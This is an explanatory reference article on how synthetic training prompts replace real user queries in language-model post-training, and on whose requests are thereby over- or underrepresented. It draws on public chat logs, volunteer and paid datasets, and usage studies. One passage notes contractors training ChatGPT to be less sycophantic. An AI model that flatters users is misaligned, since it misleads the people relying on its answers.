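# Whose Requests Shape AI Alignment When Synthetic Prompts Replace Real User Queries

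## Why it matters who wrote a training prompt

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text from web pages, books and code. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge, but a pretrained model does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model to follow instructions and act on the values they intend. They do this using prompts, which are the messages, questions and instructions that a user might send.

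Those prompts used to come mostly from people. Customers typed most of the training prompts for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, into OpenAI's test interface, as Chalkidis recounts in *Decoding Alignment* (2025). Language models now write many of them. A prompt is called synthetic if a model wrote it, even if the model started from human examples, and human-sourced if a person typed it, whether an ordinary user, a volunteer or a paid worker.

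A prompt written by a person records something that person wanted, even if it was only payment for writing the prompt. Replacing such prompts with synthetic ones can change the mix of languages, tasks and disagreements in the training data, and therefore whose requests the model is trained to answer.

### Where prompts enter post-training

Most current recipes combine three methods, which *WildTrace* (2026) lists as supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning. All three start from prompts but use them differently.

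In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a response worth imitating, and training makes the model more likely to give that response to that prompt. In preference training, each example pairs a prompt with a better and a worse response. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an older and less direct method. As *Value Drifts* (2025) describes it, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which response people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, while limiting how far it moves from its starting point.

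Reinforcement learning more generally needs no model responses in the dataset. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a checker or another model scores each, and training favours those that beat the average for that prompt. If every response gets the same score, none beats the average, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the prompt sources for each training stage of an open model. The 7-billion-parameter version that reasons before answering was trained on about 2.27 million supervised examples, 200,000 preference prompts and 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts. Prompts labelled as coming from WildChat, a public log of real chatbot conversations, make up under 4% of the supervised examples, about 20% of the preference prompts and about 7% of the reinforcement learning prompts. A model therefore has a separate prompt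 distribution, meaning the relative frequency of each kind of prompt, for each training stage, and the share that comes from real users may vary widely between stages.

### Who asks, who answers, who judges

Discussions of "synthetic data" often don't distinguish between who writes the prompt, who writes the response and who judges it. For InstructGPT, customers wrote most of the prompts, models wrote the responses to be compared, and about 40 contractors ranked them. For Alpaca, an early synthetic dataset, a single OpenAI model wrote both the prompts and the responses.

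Developers now commonly combine real user prompts with model-generated data. For its chat data, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) takes opening prompts from public logs of real conversations. One model writes candidate responses and a second picks the best. The first model then plays the user and writes the follow-up messages, so a conversation can open with a real request and continue with invented ones. For the open model *Apertus* (2025), a reward model scores responses to ordinary prompts, while a language model checks responses to controversial prompts, some of them from real users, against a written set of values.

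Much of the attention has gone to who judges a model's responses. InstructGPT's labellers, for example, are well known to have been unrepresentative and its data almost entirely English, and *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists both among the method's limitations. The choice of prompts also matters, because even a perfectly representative panel of judges can only compare responses to the prompts it is given. That choice is harder to examine. Chalkidis reviewed the public documentation of six model families, asking about prompts separately from labellers, and found no information on prompt selection for GPT-4 and its successors or for the later Claude models.

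Researchers can isolate the effect of the prompt by having the same model write all the responses. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, took opening messages from a log of real conversations and had Llama 3.1 405B answer them. They compared this dataset with one in which the same model had written both the prompts and the responses. With 49,052 examples in each dataset, a small model scored 6.20 out of 10 on a standard conversation test when trained on the human prompts and 5.61 when trained on the synthetic ones. With Google's Gemma 2 writing the responses and 200,000 examples in each dataset, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82.

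So the prompts themselves had an effect, though its size is uncertain. The human-prompt examples were the best-scoring ones from a much larger pool, and that selection may explain part of the gap. The test also has only 80 questions, and GPT-4 judges the answers. It measures average quality, so it doesn't show whether anyone in particular gained or lost.

In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) write the same separation as two distributions: *P(x)*, the distribution of prompts, and *P(y | x)*, the distribution of responses given a prompt. They argue that most work on synthetic data improves *P(y | x)* and takes *P(x)* as given. The rest of this reference is about *P(x)*.

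### What a small weight does

Suppose that every training prompt belongs to exactly one group of people. Post-training then tries to maximise

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{g} w_g\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_g,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $g$ for a group, such as Welsh speakers or night-shift nurses. The weight $w_g$ is the share of training prompts that come from that group, so the weights add up to 1. The group's prompts follow the distribution $P_g$, $x$ is a prompt drawn from it, and $y$ is a response that the model $\pi_\theta$ writes. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the judge's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many such draws. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO keep the weighted sum but replace the reward. Supervised fine-tuning uses the log-probability of the supplied response, and DPO uses a measure of how strongly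 the model favours the better response.

Developers already worry about such weights for tasks. The objective in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* also has a weight for each domain, such as coding or search. As the number of training environments grew, each domain supplied only a few samples per batch, "diluting the per-domain learning signal", and NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models to compensate. The weights for groups of people are more often a by-product of sourcing and filtering decisions made for other reasons.

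To see what a small weight does, write $J_g$ for the expected reward on group $g$'s prompts. Training nudges the parameters in the direction that raises $J$ fastest. For a small step of size $\eta$, the change for group $g$ is approximately

$$\Delta J_g\approx\eta\Big[\,w_g\,\lVert\nabla J_g\rVert^2+\sum_{h\neq g}w_h\,\nabla J_g\cdot\nabla J_h\Big]$$

The gradient $\nabla J_g$ is the direction in which changing the parameters would serve group $g$ better. The first term is the group's gain from its own prompts. The second is the effect of other groups' prompts, which is positive when they move the model in a similar direction and negative when they move it in an opposing one. As $w_g$ approaches zero, the first term disappears and only the effect of other groups' prompts remains.

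If a group's requests fall from 200 to 5 in a set that stays at 10,000 prompts, the group's weight drops from 2% to 0.05%. In batches of about 1,000 prompts, its requests then appear on average once every two batches, down from about 20 times per batch.

How much the group loses from this depends on the carry-over. If $\eta$ and the squared length of the group's gradient are both 1, and $c$ is the average carry-over from the other groups, the group gains $w_g+(1-w_g)c$ from one step. The values of $c$ below are invented.

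| Other people's prompts | *c* | Gain with 200 prompts | Gain with 5 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach much of what the group needs | 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.500 |
| Teach almost none of it | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Pull slightly the other way | −0.01 | 0.010 | −0.009 |

In the top row the fortyfold cut costs the group about 2% of its improvement, which nobody would notice. In the middle row it costs about two thirds. In the bottom row training used to improve the model for this group and now makes it worse. (This is the arithmetic of a single step. Over a whole training run $c$ changes, and it would have to be measured for each group.)

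There are good reasons to expect the top row for many requests. Summarising a lease takes much the same skill whoever the tenant is, and skills transfer between tasks. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, reinforcement learning on subjects such as humanities and sociology also improved results in mathematics, code and science. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports that training on single-turn requests alone added 8.3 points on a test of multi-turn conversation. Both results are about kinds of task, but groups of people may differ in what they want as well as in what they ask the model to do.

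Carry-over can fail when a prompt depends on local knowledge. Mora and colleagues illustrate this with an English prompt about Thanksgiving food, translated for German users. When the translation keeps the word "Thanksgiving", the response lists American dishes. When it uses "Erntedankfest", the German harvest festival, the response shifts to bread, fruit and potato dishes. The outcome in the bottom row is most likely where groups disagree about what a good response is, because training on the majority's prompts then teaches the model the majority's answer.

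Developers choose to maximise an average, and they could choose a different objective. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) proposes minimising the loss for whichever group is worst off, so that the average cannot hide a small group's high loss. This objective still needs some prompts from every group, because a developer cannot compute a loss on requests that are not in the data.

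The 2% in the example also needs a point of comparison. If the group makes 4% of all real requests, the original 200 prompts already underrepresented it. Human-sourced prompt sets can be far from representative, sometimes by design. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), experts gathered prompts to expose failures and kept only those on which at least one model had given an unacceptable response. Any claim that a group is missing therefore needs a reference population, such as current users, all adults or likely future users.

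Switching to synthetic prompts does not always reduce the share of rare requests. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares synthetic and real questions for testing a system that looks up documents before it answers. The synthetic questions were spread across the whole document collection, while real people's questions were concentrated on class schedules, exam deadlines and forms. Returning the same five popular pages every time scored 0.545 on the real questions and 0.233 on the synthetic ones. The study concerns testing rather than training, but it shows that a generator can overrepresent rare requests at the expense of common ones.

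### Why developers use synthetic prompts anyway

Cost is the first reason to use synthetic prompts. Human experts write good instructions, but the labour and expense limit how many they can produce, as *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Logs of real conversations are cheaper per prompt, but only a company with users has its own, and the logs contain whatever those users chose to confide. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) names privacy law, consent requirements and data-governance rules as obstacles to collecting, sharing and reusing real-user data. Synthetic prompts avoid many of these problems, although the model that writes them can still reproduce private details from its training data.

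Licensing also reduces the supply of usable examples. Ettinger and colleagues discard examples with non-commercial or unclear licences. Generating examples with a model only partly avoids this problem. NVIDIA used only examples whose sources were cleared for commercial use, so it kept about 21,700 of the more than 97,000 in one public research dataset that includes model-generated search sessions.

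Developers also look for prompts at the edge of a model's ability, because in reinforcement learning a model learns nothing from a prompt it always answers correctly. Ettinger and colleagues had the smaller model attempt each prompt eight times and dropped those it solved more than 62.5% of the time. For competitive programming, NVIDIA removed every problem that its model solved in all eight attempts, which left only about 3,500. A generator can produce hard prompts on request, but with drawbacks. When Mora and colleagues had a model make translated prompts harder, the prompts' average length rose from 406 to 1,936 characters and their wording became more alike.

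The most sympathetic reason for using synthetic prompts is that many languages and specialised fields have few real ones. In these cases, synthetic prompts can give a group more weight than it would have in the logs. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that synthetic instructions are particularly valuable in low-resource settings. They also warn that such datasets can have less authentic variation than human ones, despite claims of greater diversity.

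Translation, a common remedy, can give a language more weight in the training data without giving its speakers more weight. NVIDIA translated its English safety data into six languages, which yielded about 15,000 examples in each. A count by language would show a large gain for Japanese, for example, but none of those requests came from Japanese speakers. Mora and colleagues object that translated prompts still reflect the needs and assumptions of English speakers.

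Few developers will give up these advantages by abandoning synthetic prompts, so three practical questions remain. Whose requests are missing, relative to which reference population? Does their absence make the trained model worse for those people, or does the model learn enough from other people's requests to make up for it? If the model is worse for them, what can a developer do?

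## Who wrote the prompts in human-sourced datasets

Researchers usually judge what synthetic prompts leave out by comparing them with human-sourced ones, so it matters who wrote those. A person's request can end up in a training set by several routes. They may have used a free chatbot whose operator publishes the logs, tried a site that compares models, or posted a conversation online. They may also have volunteered for an open project, taken paid work as a prompt writer, or used a commercial chatbot whose owner trains on its users' messages. Each route attracts different people, and most of the resulting datasets contain little information about who took part.

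### Free chatbots and model-comparison sites

The best-known dataset from a free chatbot is WildChat. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) connected OpenAI's models to two web pages that anyone could use without paying or creating an account. In return, visitors had to agree twice to let the researchers collect and publish their conversations. From April 2023 through April 2024, the researchers gathered 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses.

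The pages ran on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and links to them circulated on Reddit. Zhao and colleagues think most visitors probably had ties to the IT community, and they warn that this could inflate the number of coding questions. Their figures only weakly support that worry, so the skew toward IT may have affected who visited more than what they asked about. Among the English opening prompts they classified, about 62% asked for creative writing or help with writing, 14% asked for analysis or an explanation of a decision, and under 7% asked for code.

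Location probably also affected who used the site. About 30% of the IP addresses were in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, and a free page running on the same models gave people there a way to use them. WildChat therefore greatly overrepresents these people relative to OpenAI's own customers, but for a study of all adults, it has the advantage of including people whom a company's own logs would mostly miss.

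Anonymity brings in requests that people might not make under their own names. At least one of two automated tools flagged about 10% of user messages as toxic, and most of the messages that OpenAI's tool flagged were sexual. A small number of users can account for many of these requests. One widely copied prompt for getting explicit stories out of the model appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. People with confidential problems at work had good reason to stay away, because they had just read that their conversations might be published.

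On Chatbot Arena, a model-comparison site, a visitor types a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, released a million conversations from this site and a related demo page, collected between April and August 2023 from 210,479 IP addresses. They describe most of their users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Nearly half the conversations were with the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, an open model that the site offered by default. Many of the people who used it were presumably curious about the models themselves, since someone who just wanted an answer could have asked ChatGPT, which was free and generally better.

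People testing a model often write different prompts from people who want help. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models, and finds that users put adversarial and explicit prompts early. When Zheng and colleagues sorted prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 topics, most of the questions were about coding and software. Two of the topics contained many near-copies of the same template, which scripts may have submitted in bulk, so a log of human conversations may include prompts that nobody typed individually.

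An earlier release from the same site, Chatbot Arena Conversations, has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users. The site has kept publishing conversations since then, and its visitors still come to compare models, so the same caution probably applies to the newer sets.

Neither site required registration, so the counts of "users" are counts of IP addresses. A household or university may share one address, and one person may appear under several. Language counts also vary. Zheng and colleagues count 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Zhao and colleagues, who require a language to appear in more than 100 prompts, count 65 in the same data.

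### Shared chats, volunteers and paid writers

ShareGPT let people publish their ChatGPT conversations as links, and developers used those conversations to train Vicuna. The version that Zhao and colleagues examined has 94,145 conversations, with 92% of the turns in English. People shared only conversations that they were willing to make public and thought worth showing, so a clever program or a funny poem was more likely to be included than a question about a rash.

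The rates of flagged messages fit this explanation. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 0.16% of user messages in ShareGPT and 6.05% in WildChat, even though both sets consist largely of conversations with OpenAI's models. Later cleaning of the ShareGPT data may explain part of the difference. Because the rates differ almost fortyfold, neither can be taken as typical of users in general.

Volunteers wrote the prompts for OpenAssistant, a project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte et al., 2023) reports more than 13,500 contributors, 35 languages and 66,497 conversation trees, each of which starts from one prompt and can branch into several replies. English dominates because the project grew out of the English-speaking open-source community. Spanish comes second, at about 18% of turns, because prominent figures in Spanish-speaking machine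 learning publicised the project. The amount of Spanish is therefore a poor measure of how many Spanish speakers wanted an assistant.

OpenAssistant is unusual in that its organisers surveyed contributors about themselves. According to Kilcher and colleagues, 89.1% of respondents identified as male and the median age was 26. The organisers announced the survey on Discord, a chat platform, and only 270 people answered, about 2% of contributors. Active members were more likely to see the survey and respond. They also wrote a large share of the data despite being few in number, so the survey may describe the writer of a typical message better than the typical contributor.

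The volunteers also wrote for a different purpose than ordinary users do. The project's guidelines asked for diverse and challenging prompts without typos or grammatical errors. Contributors earned points and places on a leaderboard, and other volunteers reviewed each opening prompt before it could be used to start a conversation. WildChat, by contrast, includes prompts with errors, such as one that begins "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". A model trained only on error-free prompts gets fewer examples of how people write when they are in a hurry or using a second language.

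OpenAssistant already mixed human and synthetic text in early 2023. Some contributors pasted in text from ChatGPT. The organisers banned those they caught and deleted their messages. They searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", which would catch copied responses more easily than copied prompts. The published data also includes 8,576 messages that the organisers label as synthetic.

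Paying contributors gives a developer more control over who takes part, though few developers have used it to recruit widely. Zheng and colleagues count 338,704 conversations from 143 people in Anthropic's early dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, all in English. That averages more than a thousand per person, so one worker's habits and interests could noticeably affect the whole set. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly's 15,011 examples, also all in one language. Because they all worked at one technology company, they were a narrower group than the description "expert-written" might suggest.

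Developers who pay people can at least find out who they are. All the participants in the DeepMind study *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language. Of these, 54% were women, 81% were White and 72% were under 45. The panel was close to the British population in sex and ethnicity and might be reasonable for a product sold only in Britain, but it was very different from the world's population. Even *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which recruited for diversity, has a sample that skews White, Western and educated and includes only English speakers. Newer collection efforts such as Aya recruit by language for this reason.

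Paid writers have to think of something to ask, while people with a task often paste it in. Prompts in Anthropic's dataset average about 19 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). User messages in WildChat average about 296, although a minority of very long messages raises that average. Paying a more representative group would not fully solve this problem, because a nurse paid to invent a prompt may not write what she would type during a shift.

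### What companies keep

Most real requests never reach a public dataset. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI and Harvard, reports that by July 2025 about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages each week. At that rate, ChatGPT receives as many user messages in about a minute and a half as WildChat collected in over a year.

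A company's terms determine which of these messages it may train on. OpenAI lets ChatGPT's consumer users opt out of training. Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if the user agreed, but in August 2025 it asked consumer users to choose, with the training option switched on by default. Both companies' 2025 terms excluded business customers' data by default. Companies often revise these terms, so anyone relying on a log needs the terms that applied when users wrote the messages.

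These rules affect who is represented as well as who has privacy. A bookkeeper who uses her own free account may contribute prompts, while one on her employer's business plan contributes none by default. People who opt out may also differ from those who don't. Lawyers, journalists and people with stigmatised illnesses might plausibly opt out more often, but nobody outside the companies can check, because opted-out messages are also missing from the published research. Chatterji and colleagues excluded them from their sample of classified messages, along with messages from users under 18, logged-out users, and business, enterprise and education accounts.

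That makes the study's sample an awkward reference population. Because it excludes the opt-outs, it better represents what OpenAI could train on than what people ask for. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) notes that its similar data, which covers only consumer plans, understates total use for work and education.

Human reviewers still read some of these conversations. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes as part of whole conversations, and to rate and criticise ChatGPT's responses. The report draws on leaked internal documents and prompts that 404 Media had seen. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed to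 Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

At least two leading developers still use real conversations, whatever share of their prompts is now synthetic. The documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as human. The situations this training covers depend on which conversations the contractors see, and there is more than one defensible way to choose those conversations. Sampling at random from all messages gives the most weight to the people who write most, while sampling the same number from each user weights everyone equally, including people who tried the product once and left.

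Sampling conversations at random can give heavy users much more weight than light users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT* (which has the same title as the OpenAI and Harvard study), collected donated ChatGPT histories from four countries. A quarter of users had 15 conversations or fewer, and a quarter had 193 or more. In a random sample of those conversations, a user with 193 would count about 13 times as much as a user with 15. For part of their analysis, Chatterji and colleagues drew one sample in proportion to message volume and another capped at six messages per user. A company could do the same when it selects prompts for training.

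### What is known about the people

The first table below compares the prompts in the main datasets, with two studies of actual ChatGPT use at the bottom. "Unknown" means none of the works cited in this section reports the figure.

| Dataset | Size | Dates | Language | Task mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 1,039,785 conversations | Apr 2023 – Apr 2024 | 53% English, 13% Chinese, 12% Russian | Writing 62%, analysis 14%, code 7% |
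| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 conversations | Apr – Aug 2023 | 78% English | Mostly code and software |
| Chatbot Arena Conversations | 33,000 conversations | Unknown | 96 languages, shares unknown | Unknown |
| ShareGPT | 94,145 conversations | Unknown | 92% English | Unknown |
| OpenAssistant | 66,497 conversation trees | Released Apr 2023 | 56% English, 18% Spanish, 10% Russian | Many topics, shares unknown |
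| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 338,704 conversations | Unknown | English only | Unknown |
| Dolly | 15,011 examples | Unknown | English only | Unknown |
| *OpenAI and Harvard study* | About 1.1 million messages | May 2024 – June 2025 | Unknown | Practical guidance, information and writing nearly 80%; code 4% |
| *Four-country donation study* | 202,590 conversations | Dec 2022 – Feb 2026 | Mainly English; Portuguese in Brazil | Personal 55–64%, the rest work and coursework |

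The task figures come from different classifiers, so they are only roughly comparable. For example, much of what WildChat's scheme counts as "writing" would fall under other categories in OpenAI's.

The second table covers the people who wrote the prompts.

| Dataset | Sex | Age | Country | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Unknown | Unknown | US 22%, Russia 16%, China 10% | Unknown |
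| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chatbot Arena Conversations | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| ShareGPT | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAssistant (270 survey answers) | 89% male | Median 26 | Unknown | Varied |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dolly | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
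| *OpenAI and Harvard study* | 52% feminine names, July 2025 | Under-26s send nearly half of adults' messages | Worldwide, shares unknown | Known for a subset |
| *Four-country donation study* | 66% male | Medians from 24 (Pakistan) to 32 (Brazil) | India 44%, Brazil 20%, Nigeria 19%, Pakistan 16% | Unknown |

The two big public logs have so many gaps that nobody can directly calculate how many of their prompts came from women, pensioners or people who left school at sixteen. A researcher can have a model guess from the text, but the model would have to rely on stereotypes about what such people ask. Without a count of each group's original prompts, it is hard to use these logs to test claims that a synthetic dataset has lost a group's requests.

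### How actual users compare

Judging by their first names, ChatGPT's early users were mostly men. Chatterji and colleagues found that, among active users whose names could be classified, about 80% had typically masculine names in the first few months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the same research, reports that the share with typically feminine names was 37% in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025. That share was still growing by the first quarter of 2026.

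OpenAI does not ask users for their gender, and inferring it from names leaves out everyone whose name is not typical of one gender. The global figure also does not show the large differences between countries. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that usage in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali is still concentrated among people with masculine names, while OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* reports that the gap in India is narrowing.

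These figures give a rough coverage ratio for women in OpenAssistant, which is their share of the prompts divided by their share of the reference population's requests. If 89.1% of contributors were male, at most 10.9% were women. About 20% of ChatGPT's users in its first few months had feminine names, so the ratio against that group is at most 0.55. It falls to at most 0.29 against users in January 2024 and 0.21 against users in July 2025. Only the broad pattern is reliable, because the calculation uses shares of people in place of shares of prompts and relies on a small survey. Women were underrepresented in the project even compared with ChatGPT's early users, and the gap has widened because their share of ChatGPT's users has grown while the dataset has stayed the same.

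Age gives a different result. Users under 26 send nearly half of all messages from adults on ChatGPT, so the median age weighted by messages is about 26, the same as the median age in the OpenAssistant survey. The volunteers were therefore about the right age to represent current users, weighted by how much they write, but both groups are far too young to represent all adults. A developer who wants to serve people who don't yet use chatbots would need to give older people's requests more weight than they have in any of these sources.

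Users' languages have also shifted, and OpenAI reports that by June 2026 more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly used a language other than English. WildChat comes fairly close to that share, with 47% of its turns in languages other than English, compared with 22% for LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 8% for ShareGPT. But WildChat's non-English turns are mostly in Chinese and Russian, while the leading non-English languages on ChatGPT are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Spanish makes up less than 3% of WildChat.

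Chatbot use has also changed. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of ChatGPT's consumer traffic in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this mainly to existing users changing what they did, rather than to new kinds of people signing up. A log from 2023 may therefore be out of date even for the people in it.

WildChat's later releases reduce this problem because they run to July 2025, but people still enter the dataset by the same route. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, applied OpenAI's categories to 37,845 Australian conversations from the longer version. Most were related to work, and most asked the model to produce something. On ChatGPT as a whole, work made up a minority of use by 2025, and people asked for information or advice more often than for output. Some of the gap may come from definitions, because the Australian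 study counts academic and other productivity-oriented requests as work.

### Local uses that global categories hide

The most detailed evidence on how people outside wealthy countries use ChatGPT comes from the donated histories mentioned above. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site for paid online piecework. Each participant downloaded their complete ChatGPT history from OpenAI, ran a script on their own computer to remove names and contact details, and uploaded the rest. Participants also stated their age and gender, so the researchers didn't need to guess from names. The dataset contains 202,590 conversations, some from as early as the month after ChatGPT's launch.

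Donated chat histories have an advantage over WildChat and ShareGPT because people wrote the prompts in the ordinary product before deciding to share them. The donation then covers everything still in the account. Relying on donations can still exclude people who have something to hide or who don't want to sell their history for roughly the local minimum wage.

The researchers sorted the conversations in two ways. First, they used OpenAI's 24 topic categories and its published instructions for classifying conversations. The results closely resembled OpenAI's global findings. Then they derived new topics from the conversations themselves. Software converted each conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped similar conversations within each country into 500 small clusters, and merged these into 36 to 53 topics per country. Models drafted and checked the topic names,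 and the researchers reviewed them.

With this method, the countries looked much less alike. The largest topic in Pakistan was translation between Urdu and English, at 7.2% of conversations. In India and Brazil it was health and wellness, at 8.0% and 9.2%. Current affairs came second in Nigeria, at 7.0%. Self-reflection and emotional conversations made up 5.5% in Brazil but did not reach the top 15 topics anywhere else. Religious questions were prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan. Under OpenAI's scheme, questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice can both count as "Practical Guidance".

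A developer who replaces a log of real requests with generated ones might check that the share of "Practical Guidance" has stayed the same. The check would pass even if the new set had lost every question about fasting during illness and gained an equal number about houseplants. Finer categories improve the chance of noticing the change, but only if someone has already looked at the requests from that country.

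Many of the conversations also mixed categories that designers tend to keep separate. The researchers read 100 conversations per country in which users mainly expressed feelings or reflected, and nearly all also contained a request. One Nigerian user, for instance, had paid a large sum to an online seller who then stopped replying, and wanted to know what to do. These conversations were also less often in the country's main language. In India, 69% were in English, compared with 89% of conversations in which the user wanted a task done, though most of that gap reflects differences in topic. An English-only collection of task requests would miss much of what these users write.

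Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe the sample's serious limits at length. The participants were digitally literate, mostly proficient in English and willing to do piecework online, and many were students. Two thirds were men, although women were a majority in Brazil. Earning money online, which people recruited from a piecework site would naturally ask about, was among the top five topics in India and Pakistan. Anyone who reaches AI through WhatsApp or a search engine is absent. Since the samples differ from country to country, the differences in topics may partly reflect who signed up. The groups are also small. Of 21 differences by gender or age that at first looked reliable, only four still did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

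The study can't show what share of Pakistanis' requests involve translation. Even without exact percentages, it shows that some uses common among real users in a country don't appear in the categories that companies publish.

### Early users in current training sets

None of these datasets is a random sample of any population that a developer is likely to care about, although people typed most of the prompts. WildChat is probably the broadest of the public ones. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model on each of several datasets and measured how well it predicted the prompts in the others. The model trained on WildChat did best on OpenAssistant and ShareGPT, apart from the models trained on those sets themselves. This is evidence that WildChat covers a wide range of requests, but it doesn't show that each kind appears as often as it should. A group's weight in training depends on how often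 its requests appear.

LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAssistant and the first year of WildChat also date from a period when chatbot users were much more likely to be men, and when finding a free demo or a volunteer project took some interest in the technology. People who started later, for help with a prescription or a child's homework, could not have contributed to them. Developers still use these datasets because they are large, public and already cleaned. The Olmo 3 recipe, for example, uses WildChat. When developers use an old log as seeds for synthetic prompts, the model generating them starts from the requests of those early users.

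## What models ask for when they write the prompts

Some developers of open models publish enough about their data to show roughly how far synthetic prompts have replaced human ones. In the best-documented recipes, about 7% to 19% of the supervised fine-tuning prompts were requests that people typed to a chatbot. The rest came from models, collections of problems, and sources whose authorship is unclear.

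### How much of a current recipe people wrote

Ettinger and colleagues list the prompt sources for Olmo 3, and *Apertus* includes a similar list for its supervised examples. The table below sorts those sources by origin. The human-sourced column counts WildChat, OpenAssistant and Aya, a multilingual set written by volunteers. The synthetic column counts only sources whose prompts clearly came from a model, so the true synthetic share is probably higher.

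| Training set | Human-sourced | Synthetic, at least | Translated | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct, supervised (2.15 million) | 19% | 26% | None listed | 55% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, preference (260,000) | 14% | 18% | None listed | 68% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, supervised (2.27 million) | 8% | 10% | None listed | 82% |
| Apertus, supervised (4.18 million) | 7% | 7% | Under 0.1% | 85% |
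| Nemotron 3 Ultra, supervised | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

The last column is large partly because many training prompts aren't requests in the ordinary sense. Maths, science and coding sets make up 72% of the examples for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons before answering, and some of its maths prompts appear up to 16 times. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* takes coding problems from competition sites such as Codeforces. A person may well have written such a problem, but to test other people, not because they needed the answer.

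For Apertus, most of the uncertainty comes from SmolTalk2 and WikiQA, which together supply 52% of the examples. If models wrote all of those prompts, the synthetic share would be about 59%.

NVIDIA gives sizes for many parts of the Nemotron 3 Ultra data but no overall breakdown by author. The data includes all three kinds of prompt. The chat data opens with real messages, and models wrote many of the tasks that involve tools. For Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese, NVIDIA had a model translate English examples in maths, code and science. Two thirds of the safety examples are also translations.

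Closed laboratories disclose much less. Neither OpenAI's terms nor Anthropic's state what share of the training prompts came from users. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the post-training data behind most leading models is not public, including for many models whose weights anyone can download. The figures in the table may be a poor guide to ChatGPT or Claude, because a company with hundreds of millions of users has far more real prompts to draw on than an open project.

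### From seed tasks to web documents

Self-Instruct, one of the earliest methods, starts with a short list of seed tasks written by people. A model sees a few of them as examples and writes new ones. Software discards any that are too close to an existing task and adds the rest to the list, where they can serve as examples in later rounds. Alpaca's developers used this approach to turn 175 seed tasks into 52,000 prompts (Zhu, Xu et al., *From Real to Synthetic*, 2025). A typical result is "Give three tips for staying healthy."

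The interests of whoever wrote the seed tasks limit the prompts a model generates from them. A stronger generator doesn't remove this limit. In *MAGPIE* (2024), Xu, Jiang and colleagues ran Self-Instruct with Llama 3 8B, a much newer model than Alpaca's, and the resulting 100,000 examples still mostly followed the patterns of the seed tasks.

Evol-Instruct has a model rewrite an existing prompt, usually to make it harder. "What should I pack for a week in Oslo?" might become a request for a packing list that fits in one cabin bag, covers a formal dinner and weighs under eight kilos. The subject stays the same, so the method adds difficulty without representing more people, and very few travellers need the second version. Developers still use the method for code, and one resulting dataset, Evol CodeAlpaca, supplies 5% of the supervised prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct.

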